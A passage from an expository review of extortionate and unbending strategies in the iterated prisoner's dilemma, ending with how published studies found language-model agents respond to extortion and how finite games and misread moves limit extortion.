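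Bob can also choose how generous to be. The table shows how different generosity factors do against an extortioner with χ = 3, against a copy of his own strategy when each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, and against a player that always defects.

| Bob's factor | Alice's score | Bob's score | Cost of refusing | With a copy, 1% errors | Against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
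| 1.5 | 1.86 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 2.89 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 0.51 | 2.93 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.41 | 2.95 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.86 | 1.62 | 0.29 | 2.97 | 0.56 |

A more generous Bob recovers from errors faster and loses less by refusing extortion. But he also loses more to a player that always defects, and he gives Alice less reason to change. At a factor of ten, she loses only 0.14 points a round by extorting him instead of splitting evenly, which she might not notice. A factor between 1.5 and 2 looks like a better compromise, since Bob loses only a few hundredths of a point with honest partners and the factor stays below Stewart and Plotkin's limit of about two for large populations.

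### Which strategies are unbending

Chen and Fu found four classes of memory-one strategy against which φ makes no difference, then worked out which members of each class also meet the condition on χ.

| Class | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting the other player | PSO Gambler |
| B | Never cooperates after a round in which only one player cooperated (only if T + S < 2P) | Win-stay lose-shift |
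| C | Cooperates at the same rate after every outcome except mutual defection | Strategies close to (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| D | ZD strategies with a baseline above P | Generous strategies |

An unbending strategy can still treat honest partners poorly. Class D includes ZD strategies with a baseline between P and R, such as (7/8, 0, 7/8, 1/8), which has a baseline of 2 and a factor of two. An extortioner facing this strategy does best to ask for an even split, which gives each player only 2. Two copies of the strategy also get 2 each. Against a partner that always cooperates, the strategy gets 3.25 and the partner gets 2.63. Within this class, only the generous strategies, with a baseline of R, cooperate fully with each other.

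The PSO Gambler in class A, named after the particle swarm optimisation that produced it, is roughly (1, 0.52, 0, 0.12). The parameter φ cancels because mutual cooperation ends only when Alice defects and resumes only after a round in which she exploited Bob, and both rates are proportional to φ. To meet the condition on χ as well, Bob must be slow to restart cooperation after mutual defection. With the usual payoffs, if he forgives Alice's exploitation half the time, he must restart cooperation less than about 21% of the time.

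The Gambler holds an extortioner with χ = 3 to 1.91 and earns 1.30 itself, both lower than when the generous strategy faces the same extortioner. Chen and Fu describe the Gambler as robust to noise because two Gamblers lose cooperation only in proportion to the error rate. That is true when errors are rare enough, but the constant of proportionality is large because two Gamblers take about 100 rounds on average to return to mutual cooperation after one mistake. With a 1% error rate, they average 2.09, less than tit-for-tat's 2.25.

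### Win-stay lose-shift

Win-stay lose-shift is unbending only if T + S is less than 2P, which is not true of the usual payoffs. With those payoffs, an extortioner facing it earns

(8χ + 2)/(3χ + 2).

This is about 2 when χ is just above 1, 2.36 when χ is 3, and close to 2.67 when χ is very large. All of these are below the 3 she would get from cooperation at exactly χ = 1 if no errors interrupted it. So she does best by being completely fair, but she will not discover this by lowering her demand gradually, because going from χ = 3 to χ = 1.5, for example, reduces her score from 2.36 to 2.15.

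In the game with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −3, her score instead falls as χ rises, from about −0.33 just above χ = 1 to −0.45 at χ = 2 and −0.52 at χ = 3.

Win-stay lose-shift has another weakness with the usual payoffs. It cooperates every other round against a player that always defects. The defector therefore averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as from mutual cooperation, while win-stay lose-shift averages 0.5.

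### Effects on learners and populations

A fixed unbending strategy can also influence learners that are not extortioners. Chen and Fu's *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023) examines a learner in the donation game that reacts only to the other player's last move and gradually adjusts its two cooperation probabilities to earn more. Class D strategies always lead it to cooperate fully with a cooperator, but class A strategies may not. Suppose cooperation costs 1 and gives the other player 4, and Bob plays (1, 3/4, 0, 5/16). A learner that never cooperates after a defection, and cooperates less than one time in seven after cooperation, drifts towards always defecting. It then earns 2.22 a round instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, but any small move towards cooperation lowers its score.

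Always defecting can even be the learner's best reply to some class A strategies if the benefit of cooperation is less than about 1.62 times its cost. Chen and Fu also let both sides learn, and found that an unbending player could still bring about fairness and cooperation as long as it stayed partly unbending.

Unbending strategies also do well in populations. Chen and Fu simulated a population of 100 players and found that the Gambler, tit-for-tat and a generous strategy were all more common than average, while extortioners almost disappeared when selection was strong. Selection favours the Gambler over an extortioner with an extortion factor of two in any population of three or more players.

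Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) placed players on a grid where each interacted only with four neighbours, in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*. When the only other players were unconditional cooperators, extortioners eventually made up about half of the population if the extortion factor was high enough. When Gamblers were also present, they were the most common type at an extortion factor of four, and the extortioners' share fell below a third. The Gamblers' share hardly changed as the extortion factor rose.

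Both population models use error-free scores, in which two Gamblers playing each other get 3 each. With a 1% error rate they get only 2.09, so these results are better evidence for unbending strategies that recover quickly from errors, such as generous ones, than for the Gambler.

### Friendly rivals

Generous strategies accept a lower score than an opponent that doesn't cooperate. Tit-for-tat avoids this but cannot recover from errors. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) looked for strategies that avoid both problems. They call a strategy a partner if two copies playing each other get R each and no opponent can pull its score below R without also falling below R. A rival never averages less than its opponent. A friendly rival is both a partner and a rival, even when errors occur.

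Bob has to forgive mistakes and punish deliberate defections without knowing which he has seen. If he remembers only one round and never randomises, he cannot do both. He must defect after being exploited, or Alice could exploit him every round. He must also defect after mutual defection, or she could exploit him every other round by always defecting. The only such strategies that cooperate after mutual cooperation are tit-for-tat and (1, 0, 0, 0), and neither recovers from errors.

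With a longer memory it becomes possible, though rare. Murase and Baek found eight friendly rivals among the 65,536 deterministic strategies that remember two rounds. Among those that remember three, a supercomputer search found about seven trillion, or roughly one in 2.6 million. They chose one that people can easily understand and named it CAPRI after its five rules:

1. Cooperate after mutual cooperation.
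2. Accept punishment after mistakenly defecting.
3. Punish the other player's defection by defecting once.
4. Recover cooperation if either player cooperates during mutual defection.
5. In all other cases, defect.

If one of two CAPRI players defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round while the first cooperates, and then both cooperate again. Each gets 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. An extortioner accepts punishment less reliably and soon ends up in mutual defection with CAPRI. Neither will cooperate first, so both average 1 point per round. The table compares CAPRI with the other strategies when errors are very rare.

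| Bob's strategy | With a copy | Extortioner's score (χ = 3) | Bob's score against her | Bob against constant defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.36 | 1.45 | 0.5 |
| Generous, factor of three | 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0.69 |
| PSO Gambler | 3 | 1.91 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| CAPRI | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CAPRI does not depend on the exact payoffs, whereas a ZD player has to calculate its probabilities from them. Bob can also announce it publicly, since knowing his rules does not help anyone outscore him. Murase and Baek proved that selection never favours a mutant replacing a friendly rival, whatever the population size. CAPRI did very well in almost all the conditions they simulated, although its competitors were all reactive strategies except for one other friendly rival.

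But CAPRI cooperates reliably only with some strategies. Tit-for-tat, for example, answers CAPRI's retaliation with another defection instead of accepting the punishment. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake, the pair falls into mutual defection and stays there until CAPRI cooperates by mistake. If both make rare errors at the same rate, they spend about half of the game in mutual defection, and each averages a payoff of 2 per round.

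A partner that always cooperates does even worse. If CAPRI defects by mistake and the partner does not retaliate, CAPRI keeps defecting. When errors are rare, CAPRI's average payoff approaches 5 and the partner's approaches 0. Murase and Baek chose strategies that outscore unconditional cooperators to keep them from spreading by drift. Exploiting such partners is a serious flaw in a bargainer that should treat trusting partners fairly.

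A strategy's ability to correct errors also depends on the kind of mistake and the order of moves. CAPRI's rules deal with mistaken moves, but players can also misread each other's moves. *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (2020) extends the approach to groups and argues that its strategy can also correct misreadings if they are rare enough. When players take turns instead of moving simultaneously, even win-stay lose-shift can no longer correct errors, according to *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013).

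### Adjusting to the partner

Bob could also change his strategy according to his partner's record. For example, he could start with a generosity factor of three and reduce it to 1.5 if he suspects extortion. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, this would lower Alice's score from 2.50 to 1.86 and his own from 1.50 to 1.29. If he wrongly suspects an honest partner who also uses a factor of three, then with a 1% error rate his average falls only from 2.95 to 2.94 and his partner's from 2.95 to 2.92. Because a false alarm lowers both scores so little, Bob can act on weaker evidence than he would need before defecting permanently.

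If he refused only the extortioners who seemed likely to yield and gave in to the rest, he would give every extortioner a reason to look as if she will never change, and he would reward those who succeeded. He might still be tempted to do this, because giving in to an extortioner who never changes gets him 0.41 more a round than refusing her.

DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, designed a learning algorithm that adjusts to its partner but refuses to reward unfair demands. They call it LAFF, for "Lead and Follow Fairly". It switches between four methods:

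- The follower learns the most profitable reply to the opponent by trial and error. If it still earns less than a set fair value, it starts enforcing a fair split instead.
- The bully tries to enforce the split that is best for LAFF.
- The fair leader cooperates on equal terms and punishes departures from them.
- The cautious player secures the most that LAFF can guarantee whatever the opponent does, unless the opponent earns more than its fair share.

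LAFF starts with the follower and an ambitious target. It moves on to the next method only when its average falls too far below the current target. As the target drops, LAFF returns to the follower between the other methods.

Suppose LAFF sets the fair value at 3 and meets an extortioner with χ = 3. The follower could earn at most 1.91 against her, so LAFF starts enforcing an even split. It cooperates only if she cooperated in both of the last two rounds. One round of punishment would not deter her, because she gains 2 points by defecting and loses only 2 in a round of mutual defection. Since an extortioner never resumes cooperation after mutual defection, both players soon average 1 point per round.

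DiGiovanni and Tewari proved that an opponent whose fixed strategy denies LAFF its fair value will, with high probability, earn no more than its own fair share in the long run. The proof requires the opponent to make every move with positive probability, so it covers an extortioner who makes occasional errors but not one who follows her strategy exactly. The formal definition also includes a condition that the prisoner's dilemma never meets, but the conclusion still holds there because an opponent facing constant defection earns at most 1.

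They then tested LAFF and seven other algorithms in 11 games of 200,000 rounds, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. An algorithm that always bullied averaged 0.91 as first player against a simple learner but only 0.61 against LAFF. Two copies of LAFF averaged 0.77 and 0.74. Someone whose counterpart uses LAFF therefore does best to use it too. However, a bully paired with a simple learner is also an equilibrium, so people will not necessarily choose LAFF.

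LAFF is less suitable for protecting honest partners. Its follower would learn to defect against a partner that always cooperates, and its bully method tries to take the larger share from any learner that will accept less. It can also punish a partner that has a different but reasonable idea of fairness. In three of the 11 games, it kept losing ground against opponents it should have learned to deal with. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that their tests for switching methods were hard to tune and that even longer games might be necessary.

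### What no strategy can guarantee

Some of these problems have no general solution. DiGiovanni and Tewari cite an example in which Bob's partner either always cooperates or plays (1, 0, 0, 0), which never cooperates again after a defection. Bob does best by defecting against the first and cooperating with the second. He can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation with the unforgiving one. This matters little if Bob does not want to exploit cooperators, but he faces the same problem whenever he has to test a partner that might never forgive him.

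Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved more broadly that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner that adapts to it, even if the partner is forgiving. The result covers every conceivable way of adapting, including ones no sensible designer would choose. A bargainer can do better if it can safely assume something about how its partners respond.

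*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) measures regret by comparing a player's result with what a different strategy would have earned once the opponent's reactions are taken into account. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure, whereas the usual measure penalises them for not defecting. In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to the length of the game. To keep it lower, Liu and colleagues limit how strongly players' moves can depend on the distant past and how much the comparison strategy can change over time. These limits exclude a partner that punishes one old defection forever.

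Like the usual guarantees, low regret of this kind does not protect Bob from extortion, because the best reply to a fixed extortioner is still to give in. If he uses the generous strategy against an extortioner with χ = 3, his regret stays at 0.41 per round however long they play. DiGiovanni and Tewari accept the same trade-off by excluding exploitative opponents from their low-regret guarantee.

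## How language-model agents respond to extortion

A company that wants an automated bargainer may give written instructions to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, and let the model choose each move instead of programming one of these strategies. The training text includes much of the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, but we can't infer from this whether the model will give in to an extortioner, refuse, or treat it like any other partner.

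Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, ran the most direct test. They put five language models in the place of the German students from the 2013 experiment, against the same two extortionate and two generous programs. The models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Two are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained to follow requests and answer directly. The other three are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

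Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program, with the usual payoffs. The prompt included the exact number of rounds and an instruction to maximise total score, but not the name of the game or a description of the partner.

Jung and colleagues used two measures:

- **Discrimination** is the model's rate of cooperation with the generous programs minus its rate with the extortionate ones.
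- **The drop after exploitation** is how often the model cooperates after mutual cooperation, minus how often it cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and the program defected.

| Model | Type | Discrimination | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
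| Gemma-3-12B | Instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |

The reasoning models averaged +0.29 on discrimination and the instruction-tuned models −0.03. For comparison, the German students' cooperation rates give +0.34. But the averages hide large differences, since Olmo behaved much more like Gemma than like Qwen3. With only five models, from different developers, we can't conclude that reasoning itself caused the gap.

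### Is discrimination a good sign?

A player trying only to maximize its points should cooperate with all four programs for 29 rounds and defect in the last one, which would make its discrimination about zero. Jung and colleagues, however, treat high discrimination as a success. The table shows the average total that three simple strategies would earn against each program in a 30-round game, and the discrimination of each strategy.

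| Strategy | Strong extortion | Mild extortion | Mild generosity | Strong generosity | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 55.0 | 73.4 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32.5 | 39.7 | 90.0 | 90.0 | +0.89 |
| Always defect | 30.0 | 30.0 | 50.3 | 69.3 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat discriminates far better than any of the five models, but it earns 22.5 points less than full cooperation against the strong extortioner. Always cooperating earns the most points in every column and always defecting earns the fewest, yet both get the same discrimination score.

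Discrimination therefore measures how much a model refuses extortion, and refusing may or may not be wise. Refusing extortion from these fixed programs only lowers a model's score, but the models could not know that the programs were fixed.

The comparison with people is also imperfect because only the models knew when the game would end. A model that knows which round is last can reason backwards from it to justify defecting against any partner.

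### Two ways of failing

Qwen3's written working shows one way a model can refuse extortion without meaning to protest. In an excerpt from round 3, it uses p for the chance that its partner cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is larger for every p, so Qwen3 defects. In an excerpt from round 14, it estimates p as 0.5 from the record, compares 1.5 points for cooperating with 3 for defecting, and defects again.

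This arithmetic is correct for a single round but leaves out how the model's move affects the partner's next one. Jung and colleagues call this failure short-horizon optimisation. It protects a model from extortion but would also make it defect against an honest partner. Qwen3 can't always have reasoned this way, or it would have treated the generous and extortionate programs alike.

The other failure is what they call passive compliance, a reluctance to retaliate after being exploited. They attribute it to the instruction-tuned models. Llama is the clearest case, since it cooperated more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

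Llama did not put pressure on the extortioners, but calling its behavior "compliance" may be too generous. A fully compliant model would at least earn the 55 points available against the strong extortioner. Llama's drop of −0.28 means that it cooperated after mutual cooperation at most 72% of the time, since its rate after exploitation cannot exceed 100%. It defected the rest of the time, which loses points against all four programs.

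### What a prompt can change

Jung and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt for Qwen3 and Llama, stating that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total score.

| Model | Discrimination before | Discrimination after | Drop before | Drop after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.53 | +0.80 | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12 | −0.10 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

Qwen3 improved with the one-sentence reminder because it kept cooperating with the generous programs. Its cooperation with the extortionate ones collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. This is a real gain for a bargainer that should refuse extortion and cooperate with honest partners. But if the reminder had made Qwen3 better at maximising its total score, it should have cooperated more with the extortioners too. Llama hardly changed, so the reminder seems to help only a model that can already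 work out the consequences.

Jung and colleagues also used a longer prompt that told models to act as "resilient cooperators" by cooperating by default, treating an occasional defection as a mistake, punishing it briefly and then trying to restore cooperation. This is close to a generous strategy in plain English. They formed groups of five copies of a model, and every pair in a group played ten rounds without knowing each other's identity. In some groups, two copies had the prompt.

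With these two present, cooperation among the unprompted copies rose by 14 percentage points for Qwen3 and 12 for DeepSeek, barely changed for Olmo, and fell by about 12 points for Llama and about 9 for Gemma. The prompted copies also cooperated less in these mixed groups than when all five had the prompt, by 4 points for Qwen3 and 24 for Gemma. Instructions to be resilient therefore did not produce a fixed strategy, and Jung and colleagues did not test those instructions against the extortionate programs.

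Instruction-tuned models responded to a partner's record when the prompt summarised it. In single-round games with strangers, Jung and colleagues gave each stranger a public score from −5 to +5 and a short history of moves. Instruction-tuned models cooperated 37 percentage points more with high-scoring strangers than with low-scoring ones, and reasoning models 53 points more. A bargainer built on a weaker model might therefore do better if separate software analysed the partner's record and added a description of the partner to the prompt.

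### Tournaments without known extortioners

Other researchers have entered language models in tournaments, which test them against more kinds of opponent but reveal less about extortion. For *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments. Most began with 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. The classic strategies included tit-for-tat, win-stay lose-shift and a Bayesian player, but no extortioner. After each of five phases, strategies with higher average scores gained copies and the others lost them.

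The models saw the match history and the chance that each round would be the last. When that chance was 10%, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated in 88% of its moves and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 85%. The number of GPT-4o mini copies rose from two to three and the number of Gemini copies stayed at two, while the number of Bayesian players rose to seven.

When a match had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini cooperated 2% of the time and GPT-4o mini 96%. Gemini ended with 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini died out, although their average scores were close, at 2.21 and 2.17 points a move. Gemini was right to defect, because a typical match lasted little more than one round. An extortioner would have had no time to reward anyone's cooperation. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, so a gain or loss of one or two places means little.

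Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used a much larger field of 240 classical strategies. Matches either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. They report that language models did at least as well as the best classical strategies and were usually nice, quick to retaliate and generous. The 240 strategies may have included extortioners, but Singh and colleagues describe none and give no separate result for extortion.

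The paper's scores also warrant caution. It reports that the best model cooperated in 81.4% of its moves against fixed strategies and averaged 4.25 points. Under its stated payoffs, a player that cooperates that often can average at most 3.37 points, even if its partner always cooperates. The paper also contradicts itself on whether people or models adapt faster when an opponent changes strategy.

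### Models that write a strategy in advance

A language model can also write a complete strategy before the game and leave a simple program to carry it out, so the owner can inspect and test the strategy before play begins. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, 25 of each. GPT-4o turned them all into code, and the programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

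The table shows average scores per round with the most basic prompt. In the noisy matches, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

| Pairing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative with cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| Aggressive against cooperative | 2.09 to 1.55 | 1.42 to 1.41 |
| Cooperative with cooperative, noisy | 2.62 | 2.07 |
| Aggressive against cooperative, noisy | 2.17 to 1.69 | 1.45 to 1.53 |

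Without noise, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies gained 1.09 points above mutual defection, about twice the 0.55 that its cooperative strategies gained against them. An extortioner with a factor of two would produce the same ratio, but this doesn't establish that the aggressive strategies are extortioners, because the figures are averages over many different pairs and nobody has checked whether any single strategy enforces the ratio. The result does show that a language model can write strategies that take an unequal share from others it has written. The aggressive strategies would still have earned more by cooperating fully.

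Claude's cooperative strategies gave aggressive ones almost no advantage, but they performed poorly when errors occurred. Errors lowered their average payoff against each other from 2.99 to 2.07, about what tit-for-tat players earn. When Willis and colleagues instead described a realistic situation, such as a trade negotiation, and only later asked Claude to adapt its plan to the game, the average payoff with errors rose to 2.51.

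Asking GPT-4o to criticise and rewrite its strategies made the aggressive ones more cooperative. Against cooperative strategies, they averaged 2.57 and their opponents averaged 2.53. The rewriting made aggression more profitable, though still less profitable than cooperation.

Willis and colleagues also entered the strategies in a tournament with eleven standard programs written by people, and the cooperative and neutral strategies did well. The tournament's design dates from 1996, long before Press and Dyson's paper, so it presumably included no extortioners.

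### Identifying an opponent and acting on it

To respond sensibly to an extortioner, a model must infer how its partner plays and use that to choose its moves. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examines both steps in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each of five fixed opponents, none of them extortionate. It received the last ten rounds and a statement that the game had a 70% chance of continuing after the current round.

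The researchers interrupted the model's written reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the opponent's type and one about the model's own next move. They used the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers to track how its view developed. The table compares the results before any reasoning with those at the end. The last two columns show the probability of choosing the move that earns the most against that opponent.

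| Opponent | Identified before | Identified after | Best move before | Best move after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Toss a coin | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperate until the first defection | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped against four of the five opponents. Defecting is the best move against an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector or a coin-tosser, and also against the unforgiving player once that player has started to punish. The model could therefore do well by defecting even when it misidentified its opponent.

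Reasoning halved the model's chance of making the best move against tit-for-tat, the opponent that most resembles an honest partner. In 95% of the rounds in which the model misidentified its opponent's strategy, it had considered the right one earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. As mutual defections filled the ten-round record, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects. Its probability of defecting averaged 0.73 in the last ten rounds. Even after mutual defection, the model would have done better to cooperate. With a 70% chance of each further round, restoring cooperation with tit-for-tat earns an expected 7 points, compared with 3.3 from defecting for good.

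An extortioner is likely to cause the same confusion, because during a deadlock its recent moves look the same as those of a player that always defects. A model with a short record of past moves could then keep defecting because the record no longer shows that the partner rewards cooperation, rather than to refuse an unfair split.

Models can also identify the better choice and fail to act on it. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, in a game where six players contribute to a shared fund. If the fund misses its target, everyone may lose their savings. Several models correctly identified which of two plans paid more at a given level of risk but contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. When playing with scripted partners, none of the five consistently chose the contribution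 that earned it the most.

Most of the models contributed even when there was no risk and contributing could only lose them money. Telling them that only their own payoff mattered reduced this for most of them, but more neutral wording alone did not. This game differs greatly from a two-player dilemma, but the results are a reason not to judge a bargainer by how well it explains the right strategy.

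### Differences between providers and generations

A company's bargaining agent may also behave differently after an update. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Across ten games that measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

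Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 39% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% for GPT-5 Mini. It rose among Google's "Flash" models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Neither trend holds for every model from these companies. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

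These rates are not fully comparable because the models faced different opponents. Nine of the larger models played only scripted opponents, once each per game, while the other 16 also played each other. Partners defected in about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's rounds but only 28% of Opus 4.6's. If Haiku had faced Opus's mix of partner moves and responded in its usual way, the gap between the two models would have shrunk by nearly half.

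A model's response to its partner's last move is a better guide to how extortion might affect it. Affonso reports how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated and after its partner defected. None of the 13 scripted opponents in the prisoner's dilemma was extortionate, but we can calculate what would happen if a model kept to these two rates in a long game against the strong programs from the 2013 experiment.

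| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Cooperation with generous program | Cooperation with extortioner | Model's score against extortioner | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93% | 5% | 76% | 9% | 1.10 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 3% | 48% | 5% | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65% | 5% | 37% | 7% | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67% | 18% | 48% | 25% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
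| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 22% | 19% | 21% | 1.24 | 1.71 |

On these figures, the first three models would leave an extortioner with little, for the same reason that conditional cooperation protected the German students. They would also earn less than the 1.91 they would get by cooperating fully. The last two models would give an extortioner more. Llama 3.3 cooperates more after a defection than after cooperation, as a smaller Llama model did in Jung and colleagues' experiment.

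The calculation is rough because Affonso's rates combine ten different games, most of them ten rounds long with a known end, and because a model that reads the whole record might not follow a fixed rule. A model that forgives only one defection in 20 would also usually retaliate against an honest partner's mistake. The scripted opponents made no accidental moves, so the experiment does not show whether the models would treat an apparent mistake more leniently.

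The last round also shows how models treat partners that have cooperated. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten, when the partner could no longer punish it, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in round nine to zero. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, but acknowledges that they may just not tend to reason backwards from the final round.

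### The missing test of frontier models

No one appears to have published a test of the most capable current language models against an extortionate ZD program. Jung and colleagues' experiment seems to be the only one to have tested any language model this way, and its largest model has 12 billion parameters. We can infer little from its results about how a much more capable model would respond. Such a model might recognise the program from its training text, estimate the four probabilities from the record of play, and then choose deliberately between giving in and holding out.

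The closest evidence on newer models comes from games against opponents that keep defecting. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), agents based on GPT-5.5 played five rounds of the dilemma. Adding persistent defectors lowered the overall cooperation rate from 95% to 83%. The 83% includes the defectors' own moves, so the drop does not measure how much the other agents changed their behaviour. Even a strong response to constant defection would not show that a model can handle an extortioner, because an extortioner, unlike a constant defector, rewards cooperation.

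Repeating Jung and colleagues' experiment with a frontier model would take only 6,000 moves. To separate deliberate refusal from short-horizon reasoning, the experimenters could hide the length of the game and tell the model in some games that its partner's strategy is fixed. A model that was refusing in order to win better terms should start cooperating when told this, while one that was only comparing payoffs within a round should keep defecting.

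## From the prisoner's dilemma to richer bargaining

A company's agent will rarely bargain by choosing between two moves forever. Its dealings with a supplier end at some point, it sometimes misjudges what the supplier has done, and it can concede a little or a lot. It can also make proposals, leave, or find out how the supplier has treated others. Extortion is still possible after most of these changes, but some make it cruder and others favour the target.

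### A limited number of rounds

If δ is again the probability of another round, the game's expected length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds. In *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, Ichinose and Masuda (2018) worked out which strategies can still force a fixed relation between the two expected scores. An extortioner must open with a defection, because if she cooperated in the first round against a player who always defects, she would fall behind and never catch up. She must also divide her usual probabilities of cooperating by δ.

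With the usual payoffs, a minimum-patience formula from Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, becomes

δ ≥ (2χ + 3)/(4χ + 1).

An extortion factor of three requires an expected length of at least 3.25 rounds, a factor of 1.5 requires 7, and a factor of 1.1 requires 27. Greedier extortion needs fewer rounds because Bob can catch up faster after Alice exploits him. With a factor of three, she only has to let his gain reach a third of hers. A round of mutual cooperation gives both players 2 points above P, so Bob gains as much as Alice, which quickly restores the ratio. With a factor close to one, mutual cooperation hardly changes the balance, and she needs many more rounds.

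Dimou and McAvoy proved that in a symmetric dilemma with δ below 1, no strategy can enforce a factor of exactly one, which would mean equal scores, however long its memory. Tit-for-tat, for example, falls five points behind a constant defector in the first round and never catches up. In a game with an expected length of ten rounds, that is half a point a round. They also proved that a longer memory never lets a player enforce more relations. If any strategy can enforce a relation, so can one that uses only the opponent's last move and the probabilities with which it chose its own last move.

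Alice also can't spread her defections as thinly as in an endless game, because a limited future keeps φ from being arbitrarily small. With an extortion factor of three and an expected length of ten rounds, the smallest possible φ is 1/40. At that value, she opens with a defection and then plays (1, 3/4, 7/36, 0). If Bob always cooperates and the game lasts long enough, she defects for about five rounds on average and then cooperates until the end. The expected scores are still 3.73 and 1.91, but she takes her whole extra share at the start, so a bargainer that later judged her only by her recent moves would mistake her for an honest partner.

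### Misread moves

Alice's misreadings of Bob's moves affect the relation she enforces, but Bob's own mistakes do not, since the relation holds however he plays. After mutual defection, she will sometimes think that Bob cooperated and reward him for it, so she can no longer hold a constant defector to a payoff of 1. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that extortion measured from P is impossible in such noisy games, so Alice has to measure both players' gains from a higher baseline.

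Mamiya, Miyagawa and Ichinose (2021), in *Conditions for the existence of zero-determinant strategies under observation errors*, derived how much higher the baseline must be. Suppose that Alice misreads one move in twenty and that each pair of moves still yields the usual payoffs on average. For an extortion factor of three, her baseline must be at least 1.19. With that baseline and the largest possible φ, she averages 3.66 if Bob always cooperates, and he averages 2.02, slightly more than the 1.91 he would get if she misread nothing. If Bob always defects, he averages 1.12 and she averages 0.97, so an extortioner who misreads moves can finish behind a player who refuses her.

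The table applies Mamiya and colleagues' formula to the usual payoffs. It gives the smallest factor that Alice can enforce from any baseline.

| Expected length | No misreading | 5% misread | 10% misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | Any above 1 | 1.30 | 1.77 |
| 20 rounds | 1.14 | 1.49 | 2.06 |
| 10 rounds | 1.31 | 1.74 | 2.44 |
| 5 rounds | 1.83 | 2.52 | 3.81 |
| 3 rounds | 3.50 | 5.62 | 12.67 |

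A player who misreads at least two of every seven moves cannot make her score and her opponent's rise together. Short games and misreadings thus rule out mild extortion first, leaving steeper demands that the opponent notices more easily and loses less by refusing.

Misreading also lowers the payoffs of generous strategies. At a 5% misreading rate, a generous strategy with a factor of two can have a baseline of at most 2.61, so two copies average no more than that instead of 3.

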